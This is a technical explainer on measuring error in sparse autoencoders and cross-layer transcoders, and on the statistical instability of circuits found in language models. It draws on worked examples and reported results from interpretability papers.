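The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero so that only a few features are active. The penalty also shrinks the features that stay active. For a single feature with a true strength of 10 and λ = 2, the minimum of (10 − z)² + 2z is at z = 9, so the reconstruction is 10% too small. Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

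The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and one no better than the average has an FVU of 1. An FVU means little without the size of the dictionary and the number of active features. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly using one feature for each, but it would have no structure and explain nothing.

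Larger dictionaries reduce the error, though perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to their results and got a better match when they included a constant term, which represents error that remains however many features the dictionary has. If their formula for GPT-4 holds when extrapolated, about 20% of the variance is modelling error of this kind when 32 features are active. One possible cause they mention is unstructured noise in the activations, which a sum of a few features can't capture.

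### The effect on the network's predictions

FVU counts an error in every direction equally, although the network may be sensitive to some directions and not others. A more direct test is to replace the activations with the reconstruction, run the rest of the network and measure how much its cross-entropy loss rises. This loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token.

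The loss can stay the same even when the predictions change. Suppose the original network gives the right word a probability of 0.3 and "cat" 0.6, but with the SAE inserted it gives the right word 0.3 and "dog" 0.6. The loss is the same in both cases, but the KL divergence would be above zero because it compares the full sets of probabilities.

Many papers convert the loss into a percentage called loss recovered:

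$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after zero ablation of the activations. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.2 and the loss after zero ablation is 12.0. The SAE then recovers 9.8/10 = 98%. Even an SAE that raised the loss to 3.0 would score 90%. The scores are high because zeroing the residual stream removes nearly everything the network has computed up to that layer, and almost any reconstruction is better than that.

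Gao and colleagues prefer to measure the error by the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss. In the made-up example, if a tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by 0.2, the network with the SAE inserted has the same loss as one trained with a tenth of the compute. When they inserted an SAE with 16 million features at one layer of GPT-4, the resulting loss corresponded to 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, while the loss recovered against zero ablation was 98.2%. A reader who saw only the second figure would probably think that almost nothing was missing from the reconstruction. The compute measure requires a curve of loss against training compute for comparable networks, which outsiders often lack.

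### What an SAE leaves out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of the reconstruction error can be predicted from the activations, so it is not pure noise. They took about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 networks, fitted a linear formula from the activation x to the error x − x̂ on 150,000 of them, and tested it on the rest. The formula explained about half of the variance in the error vector (15% to 72% across SAEs). A similar formula for the size of the error typically explained over 90% of its variance (range 70% to 95%).

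Shrinkage alone does not explain why the error is predictable. An error that is always 10% of x would be easy to predict, but the predicted error would then have a cosine similarity close to 1 with x, and the measured similarity was only about 0.5. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces of the activations. They also found that large SAEs do badly on mostly the same text as small ones.

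The nonlinear part of the error, which the linear formula misses, may be harder to remove. In the middle layers, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, with the number of active features held fixed. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Choosing the feature strengths with a slower, more accurate procedure cut the total FVU by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. Both parts raised the network's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

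### Comparison with random errors

In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors in GPT-2 Small were "pathological". Replacing an activation in the residual stream with the SAE's reconstruction changed the next-token predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much (by KL divergence) as replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. This suggested that SAEs were missing something especially important to the network's predictions.

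The comparison with a random error depends on how the random direction is chosen. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions but vary in only 10 of them, and the output depends only on those 10. The SAE's error will lie almost entirely within the 10, because both the activation and its reconstruction do. A direction chosen at random from all 100 dimensions has on average only a tenth of its squared length there. If the effect on the output is proportional to squared length, the SAE's error will change the output about ten times as much as a random error of the same size, even if the SAE's error is itself random within the 10 dimensions.

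Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore reran the comparison with more realistic random errors. They drew two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations and used the direction from one to the other. An earlier attempt at a fairer baseline used the direction from the original activation to a random one. That direction includes the negative of the original activation, so moving along it removes the original activation, which disrupts the output more than most changes do.

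With the new baseline, SAE errors no longer looked pathological. At layer 6 they had nearly the same effect as the random errors, although the match varied considerably between layers. SAE errors therefore seem about as harmful as ordinary differences of the same size between activations. This doesn't affect the increase in loss that Gao and colleagues measured, because that increase doesn't depend on a random baseline.

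### Replacing the MLP layers

An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder does the second job by predicting an MLP layer's output from its input. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in *Circuit Tracing* goes further. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the reconstructed output of layer ℓ is

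$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the feature strengths at layer ℓ′. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. Anthropic's largest CLT for an 18-layer research network left about 11.5% of the variance unexplained, with 88 features active per token on average. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger network, the figures were 21.7% and 235.

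When a CLT replaces every MLP layer, errors in earlier layers change the inputs to later ones. In the 18-layer network, this replacement model and the original had the same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. *Circuit Tracing* used only prompts on which the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so they were harder than average.

Other agreement figures vary widely. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for GPT-2 Small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a network with 0.6 billion weights, but on prompts from the tasks it studied. In image networks, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced only late layers, and fell when they replaced all layers for all parts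 of the image. These figures are hard to compare because the networks, prompts and extent of replacement all differ.

### A substitute that matches exactly

Matching half of the predictions is not enough to explain the original network, so *Circuit Tracing* builds a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt. It runs the original network on the prompt, records the error y − ŷ at every layer and token, and adds these errors back as constants. It also fixes the attention weights and the normalization divisors at their recorded values. Since ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y, every layer gets the same input as in the original network, and the final output matches exactly.

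This match is guaranteed for any transcoder, however bad. Suppose the network computes x² and the substitute computes 2x. At x = 3 the network gives 9 and the substitute gives 6, so the error is 3. Adding this error gives the corrected substitute, 2x + 3, which matches the network at x = 3. But at x = 4 it gives 11, while the network gives 16. Its slope at x = 3 is 2, whereas the network's is 6, so it underestimates the effect of even a tiny change by a factor of three. An exact match on one prompt is therefore no evidence that the corrected model computes its output in the same way as the network.

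### Error nodes and graph scores

Anthropic presents the local replacement model as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs, and each edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for it. Readers can therefore see which parts of the computation are unexplained. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a prompt that used scrambled spelling to request malware. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so it was impossible to trace the source of the refusal.

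Two scores summarise how much of the graph the error nodes take up. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt's tokens through features alone. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. To compute them, *Circuit Tracing* takes the absolute value of every edge and scales each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence over paths of every length is

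$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose an output depends on feature F, F depends on feature G, and G depends on a token, with an error node supplying 20% of the input at each of the three steps. The completeness score is 0.80, because 80% of every node's input comes from a feature or the token. The replacement score is 0.8³ = 0.51, because influence from the token passes through all three steps.

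For an example prompt that the 18-layer network completes with "telephone", *Circuit Tracing* gives these scores:

| Substitute | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the two substitutes account for about the same share of each node's input. The gap in the replacement scores probably comes mostly from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step loses 20% of the influence, 64% remains after two steps and 41% after four.

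Both scores use absolute values, so they can understate the role of the errors when large effects cancel. Suppose two features contribute +10 and −9 to a node and an error node contributes +1. The error is only 5% of the node's total absolute input of 20, but half of its net input of 2.

The scores also don't account for how the network computed its attention weights, because the local model holds these fixed. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". The graph omits the interesting part of the mechanism, which is that an attention head attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt", and it has no error node to mark the omission.

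A full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it and count the removed nodes as errors. For a prompt about an acronym, the trade-off was as follows:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A reader can judge from such a table how much accuracy a simpler explanation costs, which few other methods make so easy.

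Later work has improved the scores somewhat. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) limits the total number of active features across all layers instead of fixing the number in each layer. On 100 prompts, this raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617 and completeness from 0.894 to 0.902, with the same total of 360 active features per token. The comparison within that paper is fair, but its scores can't be usefully compared with CLT-Forge's because they depend on the network, the prompts and the number of active features.

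Improving one measure of error can worsen another. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues describe an attempt to make the replacement model's predictions match the original model's by training GPT-2 transcoders further. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the FVU hardly changed, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Adding a direct linear path from a transcoder's input to its output lowered the reconstruction error without improving the replacement score. The researchers suspect that such paths pass errors from earlier layers to later ones.

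### Testing the graph by perturbation

The local model matches the network exactly on the original prompt, so differences appear only when an experimenter changes something. *Circuit Tracing* tested this by switching off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recording how much later features changed in the real network. The size of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs.

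A broader test is to make the same change to both models and compare the effects on their activations. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

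The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The direction of the effect gradually became less accurate, and its size could become very inaccurate, especially for larger dictionaries. *Circuit Tracing* suggests that the fixed divisors in the local model cause the errors in size. Normalization in the real network rescales activations that grow too large, but the local model has no such correction.

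These results seem much worse than those of the case studies in the same paper, where changing a group of features usually had the expected effect, but the case studies are less demanding. They check whether an effect has the right direction, usually for several features together and at the layer where the effect is largest. The first link in a chain is also almost certain to pass. If the graph shows feature F activating G and G activating H, the strength of the link from F to G comes from the same fixed weights that the experiment uses. Suppressing F will therefore nearly always suppress G, and only the later effect on H really tests the graph.

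### A perfect reconstruction with the wrong steps

A CLT can shorten a chain of similar features to a single feature, which makes the graph easier to read. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer. *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges that this could hide real steps, for example if "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other in turn.

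*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a network small enough to check by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

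If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron,

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

which is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but never activated a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so a graph based on them would have no link from e, f, g and h to i. In the real network that link is essential, and cutting it breaks the computation. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, and they did find the second step.

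A simplified version of the lookup table has one feature for each of the four inputs that make the expression true. The feature for (1, −1, 1, −1), for example, is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). Adding up the four features gives the right value of i on all 16 inputs, but not on every other input:

| Input (a, b, c, d) | e + f + g + h | Network's output | Lookup table's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
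| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is not a valid combination of true and false, so no test on valid inputs would reveal the difference.

The penalty on active features encourages such shortcuts, because it rises little when an active first-layer feature also writes to later layers. In Anthropic's version, the penalty depends on the length of the feature's output vectors joined into one. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features that each write one of these vectors have a total length of 4.

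One reader objected that a single layer can compute this function, so it may not matter whether the explanation has one step or two. The researchers replied that the real network takes two steps, and that a CLT is meant to show how the network solved the task, not only to reproduce the result. Another reader asked for inputs on which the substitute and the network give different outputs, arguing that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions. The researchers agreed that this would be a useful test but thought faithfulness requires more, because two programs can give the same output for every input by different steps, as two sorting algorithms do.

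The first reply is convincing if the goal is to describe the mechanism. The second disagreement depends partly on what counts as a prediction. Even two programs that agree on every input will react differently if someone changes an intermediate step, and predicting the effects of such changes is one of the main uses of a circuit.

It is less clear how often this happens in language models. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers' CLT had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The researchers also studied how Gemma 2 2B completes a phrase from the MIT software license with the word "sell". Per-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these changed the prediction to "selling", both in the MIT license and in an invented one. The CLT had no matching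 features, and its graph looked like pure memorization. A reader suggested that the CLT had just missed one feature. The researchers answered that the penalty makes it likely to miss such features, but they conceded that nobody knows the true mechanism and that the CLT's graph could be correct. They proposed penalising each layer's output vector separately, but a reader who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

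Other studies have also found lookup tables. Lindsey and colleagues note that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry, but attribution graphs for addition contain separate features for particular combinations of digits. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that favour later years across a wide range of starting years. Some of the CLT's features resembled those neurons, but one contributed only when the starting year ended in 11. Goodfire chose its features using a single prompt, which may have favoured narrow ones.

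### Neurons as a substitute

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested whether the network's own neurons could serve the same purpose as transcoders. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer, about 50 per token, and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this alone worked badly, with an FVU above 1, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding that transcoders are better than pruned neurons. But when they trained one linear correction for each layer's output, the KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, although the FVU remained much higher than that of transcoders. Some of the variance that transcoders explain therefore seems to have little effect on the network's predictions.

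They also compared slopes, which distinguished x² from 2x + 3 in the earlier example. If a transcoder works the same way as the MLP layer, a small change to the input should have the same effect on both outputs. The slopes matched mainly because of what they call neuron features, whose input and output weights closely resemble those of a single neuron. These features accounted for more than half of all feature activations in late layers.

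Most other features did not reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start. With about 32,000 features, some 9,800 had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a match. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when SAEs were trained with limited compute, dictionaries from different runs were barely more alike than random ones, even though the reconstruction error had apparently stopped improving. Retraining is therefore a useful check that reconstruction error can't replace, although features that reappear could still share the same bias.

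Transcoders did have a clear advantage over neurons for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features and neurons that respond to particular two-word phrases, then checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases with transcoder features and almost none with neurons.

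## Uncertainty in the circuits found inside a network

Papers usually present a circuit as a single diagram of attention heads, MLP layers and the connections between them. But repeating the search on slightly different prompts often gives a different diagram, much as retraining a transcoder often gives different features. Repeating the search many times shows how much the diagrams vary, though few papers on circuits do this.

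### A circuit as a statistical estimate

Many automated methods find a circuit in three steps.

1. Score every connection, or edge, on every prompt. The score is the change in the output when the value passing along that edge is replaced with its value from a corrupted prompt.
2. Average each edge's scores over the prompts.
3. Keep the edges with the highest averages.

GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so scoring each one exactly is slow. Researchers often approximate the scores with edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the linear approximation of attribution patching to edges, or with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several points, as in integrated gradients.

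Méloux and colleagues point out that this procedure makes a circuit a statistical estimate. Researchers want a circuit for a behaviour in general, so the quantity they are after is an edge's mean score over every prompt that calls for the behaviour:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x')}\,[S(e, x, x')]$$

Here S is the score of edge e on prompt x with corrupted version x′. An average over a finite set of prompts differs from $\mu_e$ by a sampling error, and even a small error can change the circuit that step 3 produces. Suppose the cutoff falls between two edges with true means of 1.00 and 0.97, and each edge's scores have a standard deviation of half its mean. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.05, or 5% of the mean. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the weaker edge will have the higher average in about one in three samples of 100 prompts, which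 changes the circuit.

### Measures of variation

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. An edge that scores 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the rest has a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a CV of 0.5.

The circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit, run without the rest of the network, gives a different answer from the full network:

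$$\text{CE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \mathbb{1}\,[f_C(x) \neq f(x)]$$

The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits of 20 edges that share 14 contain 26 different edges in total, so their Jaccard index is 14/26, or about 0.54. This overlap is far above chance, since two random sets of 20 edges from GPT-2 Small would share about 0.01 edges on average.

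Two circuits can have a low index without conflicting. In one comparison by Méloux and colleagues, circuits of 7 and 448 edges had an index of 0.016. The fraction 7/448 rounds to this value, so the larger circuit must have contained all of the smaller one.

### Bootstrap resampling

The most direct way to measure sampling error would be to collect many new datasets and find a circuit with each. The bootstrap imitates this with a single dataset.

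1. From the n prompts, draw n at random with replacement. Some prompts appear more than once, and about 37% of a large dataset is left out.
2. Run the whole discovery procedure on this resample to get a circuit.
3. Repeat both steps, for example 100 times.
4. Compute the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits (4,950 pairs for 100 circuits) and take the average.

Every bootstrap resample contains only prompts from the original dataset. If those prompts all share a template, the bootstrap can't measure how the circuit would change with a different template.

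### How much circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They used three tasks, which were IOI, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the network completes a date range with a later year.

For GPT-2 Small on IOI and Greater-Than, the exact edge scores often had a standard deviation across prompts close to half their mean. EAP's approximate scores were less consistent as well as less accurate, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean.

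They then found circuits with EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap resamples. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits.

| Network | IOI | Subject-verb agreement | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 1.00 | not given |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The overall mean was 0.561. It would be 0.50 without the perfect score, which came from a circuit that consisted of a single edge in nearly every setting tested.

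Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its mean index is at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples, and otherwise publish it with a caveat. They describe this threshold as tentative. In their results, only the one-edge circuit meets it.

Circuits were more alike when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799), which they take as a sign that the general mechanism is somewhat robust to changes of wording. However, the circuit error of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI was 0.66 under the bootstrap and only 0.15 with new datasets. A gap this large suggests that the two experiments differed in more than the resampling. A circuit with an error of 0.66 also explains the network poorly, so its instability may be weak evidence about circuits that reproduce the network's answers well.

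Changing the settings could have an even larger effect. For Greater-Than in the instruction-trained network, one version of EAP-IG summed the scores and replaced activations with their means. Another took the median score and replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts. The resulting circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared only three, giving an index of 0.086. Their circuit errors were 0.19 and 0.20, so there is almost no reason to prefer either on that measure. On IOI, a different change produced two circuits that shared one edge out of 14.

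But the variation was confined to a small part of the network. Across 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, found with many combinations of settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared. The most common edge was in 91.5% of the circuits.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only EAP and its variants, on three tasks with fairly simple rules, and could feasibly compute exact scores for only one network. They also note that the Jaccard index counts every edge equally, so it could miss a stable core if the unimportant edges around it vary.

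### Which errors more data would reduce

Some of the instability reflects real differences between prompts, and using more prompts makes the average score more precise. Consistent with this, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that the overlap between repeated searches in image networks rose steadily with dataset size.

If a network uses one route for half of the prompts and another for the rest, the average over prompts may settle on a circuit that contains both routes and doesn't describe how the network processes any single prompt. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that the usual procedure can't detect this because it assumes a single mechanism for each task.

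Estimator noise comes from the approximation used to score the edges. EAP always gives the same score for the same prompt, but its error varies from prompt to prompt. More data averages out the part of the error that changes sign between prompts. If the estimate is three times too large on every prompt, as in the earlier cubic example, more data won't correct it, but exact patching will.

A third cause of uncertainty is non-identifiability, where several circuits fit equally well even with unlimited data. In the earlier example, where the output depends on A OR B, a circuit with only A gives the right output, and so does a circuit with only B. Their Jaccard index is zero, and testing more prompts of this kind will never distinguish them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness strong when two circuits with little overlap both preserve the network's performance to within a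 set tolerance.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which Méloux and others listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. Many different circuits had zero error, and the number grew rapidly with the size of the network. Different circuits can also be equally faithful in a language model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, compared several discovery methods on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. One method's circuit was as faithful as the others but contained none of the attention heads that earlier research had identified.

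Méloux and colleagues note that the instability they found is consistent with non-identifiability but could also come partly from small samples and approximation error. Repeating the search with more prompts and exact scores would help separate these causes, because any remaining instability could not come from small samples or approximation error.

### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

The bootstrap measures whether a search gives consistent results, but not how good a particular circuit is. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces five statistical tests of a given circuit.

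| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full network on about half of the inputs (40% to 60%) |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full network's |
| Minimality | Removing any edge matters more than removing most edges from random paths added for comparison |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size |
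| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits |

The tests covered six circuits. The two in networks built to have a known circuit passed the first three tests, which are the strictest. Two others were in small transformers. The one for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The well-known IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 Small failed all three.

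The equivalence test measures how often the circuit scores higher than the network, not by how much, so failing it is not always serious. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the network on every input would fail, while one that scores 5 too high on half of the inputs and 5 too low on the rest would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence if the sample is small, since it means only that the test found no clear difference. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these two tests miss a real difference.

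The published Greater-Than and IOI circuits failed on minimality because they contain unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the Greater-Than circuit, and about 20% from the IOI circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. Even so, both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's edges.

These tests assume that the researcher chose the circuit in advance. A researcher who tries many candidates and keeps the best will tend to overestimate how good it is. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) addresses this with uncertainty estimates that remain valid when researchers refine their hypotheses as results come in.

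### The choice of ablation

To run a circuit alone, an experimenter has to overwrite the values from the edges outside it. Overwriting them with zeros, averages or values from a corrupted prompt can give the same circuit very different faithfulness scores.

Suppose a network's output is a + b², where b is −1 on half of the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the circuit contains only a. Setting b to zero makes the output 1 too low, and so does setting b to its average, which is also zero. But replacing b with its value from another prompt gives exactly the right output, because b² is always 1. The first two methods give b a value it never has in practice. The swap tests only whether the output changes when b switches between −1 and 1.

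*CircuitKIT* reports such a disagreement in real networks. All twelve of its circuits, found in several families of language models, recovered at least 91% of the behaviour when the toolkit used values from corrupted prompts. If it had used zeros instead, the search would have appeared to fail on Gemma.

Shi and colleagues found that, for IOI and Greater-Than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the entire network when they used replacement values from corrupted prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. It may arise because replacing every value gives the network's normal response to the corrupted prompt, while replacing only some values creates a mixture of two runs that never occurs naturally. A score for the damage done by removing a circuit therefore means little unless the paper also states the type of ablation.

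### Is there a stable core?

Circuits with different edges might still do the same job. Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task, in which the network sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to predict D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and from a mixture of all four. They made three datasets for each of these five conditions and searched for a circuit on each dataset in five Pythia networks with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, removes an edge if doing so barely changes the output.

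In the largest network, circuits from the same frequency band had an average index of only 0.385. But in all five networks, a circuit's accuracy on another dataset from the same band averaged 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own dataset. In every network except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

A positive control makes this result more convincing. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and checked by ablation that the rules relied on different components. The same methods then detected the difference in function. In the copying task, the methods could have missed accuracy differences smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the network. Makou and colleagues also did not examine individual features or token positions, where the mechanisms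 could still differ.

When the core included only edges found in all five conditions, it recovered much less of the circuits' accuracy, only 14% in the largest network. Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because different searches can keep different routes that perform the same function.

The type of ablation also mattered. Adding edges found in only one condition to this strict core raised the largest network's accuracy by 0.756 when ablation used values from corrupted prompts, by 0.141 when it used average values and by 0.004 when it used zeros. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even those the search rejected. When Makou and colleagues did this, the strict core's accuracy in the largest network rose by 0.85, so an incomplete circuit looked nearly complete.

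*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined how circuits change with the search objective, the type of ablation, the metric and other defensible choices. For a fixed size, the circuits were more consistent than random ones, with an instability score of 0.27 against 0.42, but they differed in function. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.015, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

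The two findings may be compatible, because Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and varied the prompts, and a circuit's function seems to change less with the prompts than with the method. When they switched from ACDC to EAP-IG at the same circuit size, the circuits' accuracy fell from 79–99% of the full network's accuracy to 2–15% in the networks with more than 160 million weights.

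Sometimes a circuit varies between samples of examples, but the result of using it barely changes. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build vectors that change a model's behaviour. The circuits from two random samples of examples had Jaccard indices of 0.58 and 0.77 on two tasks, but the vectors had cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90. Each vector averages over many features, so it changes little when a few edges do. An error in the list of edges may therefore be harmless for steering but important to someone who wants to understand the mechanism.

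The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, which makes it harder to compare circuits between separately trained networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes comparing circuits by their function, position, development during training, relations to other components and geometry. Across nine training runs of each of four Pythia networks, heads that attend to the previous token appeared at similar points in training, but their positions varied more.

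### Reporting a distribution over circuits

Researchers can report how often each edge appears across many searches instead of reporting a single circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest treating their bootstrapped circuits as a first approximation to a probability distribution over circuits. Two other methods from 2026 also give inclusion frequencies but vary different parts of the procedure.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) starts from one attribution graph, like those in *Circuit Tracing*, and prunes it with several different settings. The stability of an edge is the fraction of pruned graphs that contain it. Edges with a stability of 1 form the core, those with at least 0.5 but below 1 are "contingent", and Parekh treats the rest as noise. With three settings, 2.5% of the edges were in the core and 73% counted as noise.

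If the settings ran only from strict to loose, each graph would contain the one before, and the core would just be the strictest graph. Parekh therefore combines strict limits on nodes with loose limits on edges, and the reverse. With nine such settings on 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B, the graphs had an average Jaccard index of 0.33, but the core kept 81% of the total edge weight. In a patching test on 20 prompts, the core's nodes had 57% of the effect of all the nodes that appeared in any of the graphs, compared with 20% for an equal number of random nodes.

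Parekh stresses that s(e) is a frequency within the chosen settings, not a posterior probability (the probability, given the evidence, that the edge is part of the mechanism). The attribution graph stays the same throughout, so if the transcoder behind it has learned the wrong steps, a false edge can still have a stability of 1.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) varies the data instead. The method deletes each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs the search on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component if its probability of appearing is above a threshold τ, and excludes it if its probability of being absent is above τ. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit.

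They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that a decision to include or exclude a component stays the same if somebody adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With the paper's usual settings for images, $p_{\text{del}}$ = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the fraction is 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. The paper's largest radius, 59, requires deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

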